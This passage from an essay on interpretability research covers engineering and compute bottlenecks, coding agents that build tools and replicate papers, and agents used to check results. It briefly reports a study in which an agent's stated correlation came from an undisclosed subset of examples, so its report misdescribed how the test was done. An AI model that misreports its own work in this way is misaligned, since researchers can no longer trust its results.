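Anthropic has made one of the strongest claims that engineering limits interpretability research. In its job advertisements, it first described engineering as the main obstacle, and in March 2026 it still called engineering a bottleneck. But Anthropic's researchers already have the model weights and ample computing power, so engineering is one of the few practical obstacles they still face. A university group may run out of GPUs before engineering limits its work.

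IBM's David Cox complained in June 2025 that fast inference engines don't support everything researchers can do in PyTorch, so his teams have to find workarounds or extend the engines (quoted in Ko and Chen). *Distributed Interpretability* also describes software designed for a single GPU as an obstacle to research.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name the secrecy of commercial models and a shortage of computing power as the two main challenges for researchers. They say engineering, like funding, contributes to the shortage. They also cite Bucknall and Trager, who argued in 2023 that companies should give researchers more transparent access than ordinary commercial APIs allow.

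When Nanda wrote TransformerLens, he argued for using small models because he thought many important problems needed nothing bigger. *Architecture, Not Scale* supports the related view that researchers should choose models for their design and not just their size. Neither position implies that small models are enough for every question. Sharkey, Nanda and many co-authors list interpretability on a broader range of models among the field's open problems.

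Many of these people were presenting software that addresses the problem they describe, so they had a reason to emphasise it. Their positions also conflict less than they first appear to, because the main obstacle changes with model size. Up to about 10 billion parameters, one GPU and the usual libraries are enough for most experiments, and researchers choose a model mostly based on their question and earlier work. For models that need several GPUs, software was a serious obstacle until recently. vLLM-Lens and interp-engine have removed much of that obstacle for reading and steering, but not for methods that need gradients. At 400 billion parameters and above, most university groups would need help with GPUs even if the software were perfect. For Claude and Gemini, outsiders need the owner's permission.

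### Coding agents and the cost of new tools

Coding agents have made the software much cheaper to write. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues wrote that building an interpretability tool or starting a research project often took only a few dollars and a good prompt. They introduced several tools by independent developers, including InterpKit, which can steer a HuggingFace model with a single command. TransformerLens's developers have used Claude to add support for many more models.

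Agents can also replicate published research. Zach Goldfine built MechInterp-Replication, a set of instructions and checks, while learning interpretability through the ARENA course. With it, a user can ask Claude Code or Codex to replicate a paper on a chosen model and submit the results to a shared collection. Goldfine used it to draft a replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts, using six open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A few years earlier, a student could hardly have attempted this without an experienced engineer.

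With so many new tools, researchers may struggle to find the good ones. Lin and colleagues therefore launched Interpretability Explorer, a public catalogue of tools, papers and replications that anyone can add to. A catalogue reduces the risk that two groups will ask their agents to build the same tool, but someone still has to check that each tool works.

Agents make many of the same mistakes as people. In Bai and colleagues' study, they often ran into shape errors early on and fixed them by inspecting the arrays, but other mistakes went uncorrected. One agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's logits and the model's, but three attempts to repeat the work gave 0.72. The agent had calculated the original figure from only a subset of the examples. The repeated result was better, but the agent's report would have misled readers about how it did the test.

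Agents can also do much of the checking. Bai and colleagues' agent found 67 of the 87 failures that human checkers had identified, along with 51 that they had missed. It agreed with the human checkers more than 80% of the time, but agreement fell to about 45% on average when it could not see or run the code. Researchers who publish working code can therefore get a useful check with far less than 2.2 hours of an expert's time. Because the agent missed some failures that humans caught, it is better as an extra check than as a replacement for a careful colleague.

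Cheaper code does not help every group equally. The following made-up example compares a university group with a lab team that has better tools and ten times as many GPUs. Coding agents then reduce the time each needs for programming to a tenth:

| | University group | Lab team |
|---|---|---|
| Programming before agents | 20 days | 5 days |
| Running experiments | 10 days | 1 day |
| Total before agents | 30 days | 6 days |
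| Total with agents | 12 days | 1.5 days |

The university group saves more time, and the difference between the two shrinks from 24 days to 10.5. But the lab team is now eight times as fast instead of five, because the university group spends most of its time waiting for experiments to finish. Agents therefore help outsiders catch up in what they can build, even as they fall further behind in how many experiments they can run. A lab can also use its newest model as a coding agent before anyone outside has access to it, which would increase its lead.

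There is not yet good evidence on which effect is larger. Goldfine's replication is a small hint that hardware still matters, because an agent could write the code but all six models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues hope the project will add larger models. If agents are removing the main obstacle, the size of the models in academic papers should have started to grow faster in 2026. A new version of the 184-paper survey could test that.
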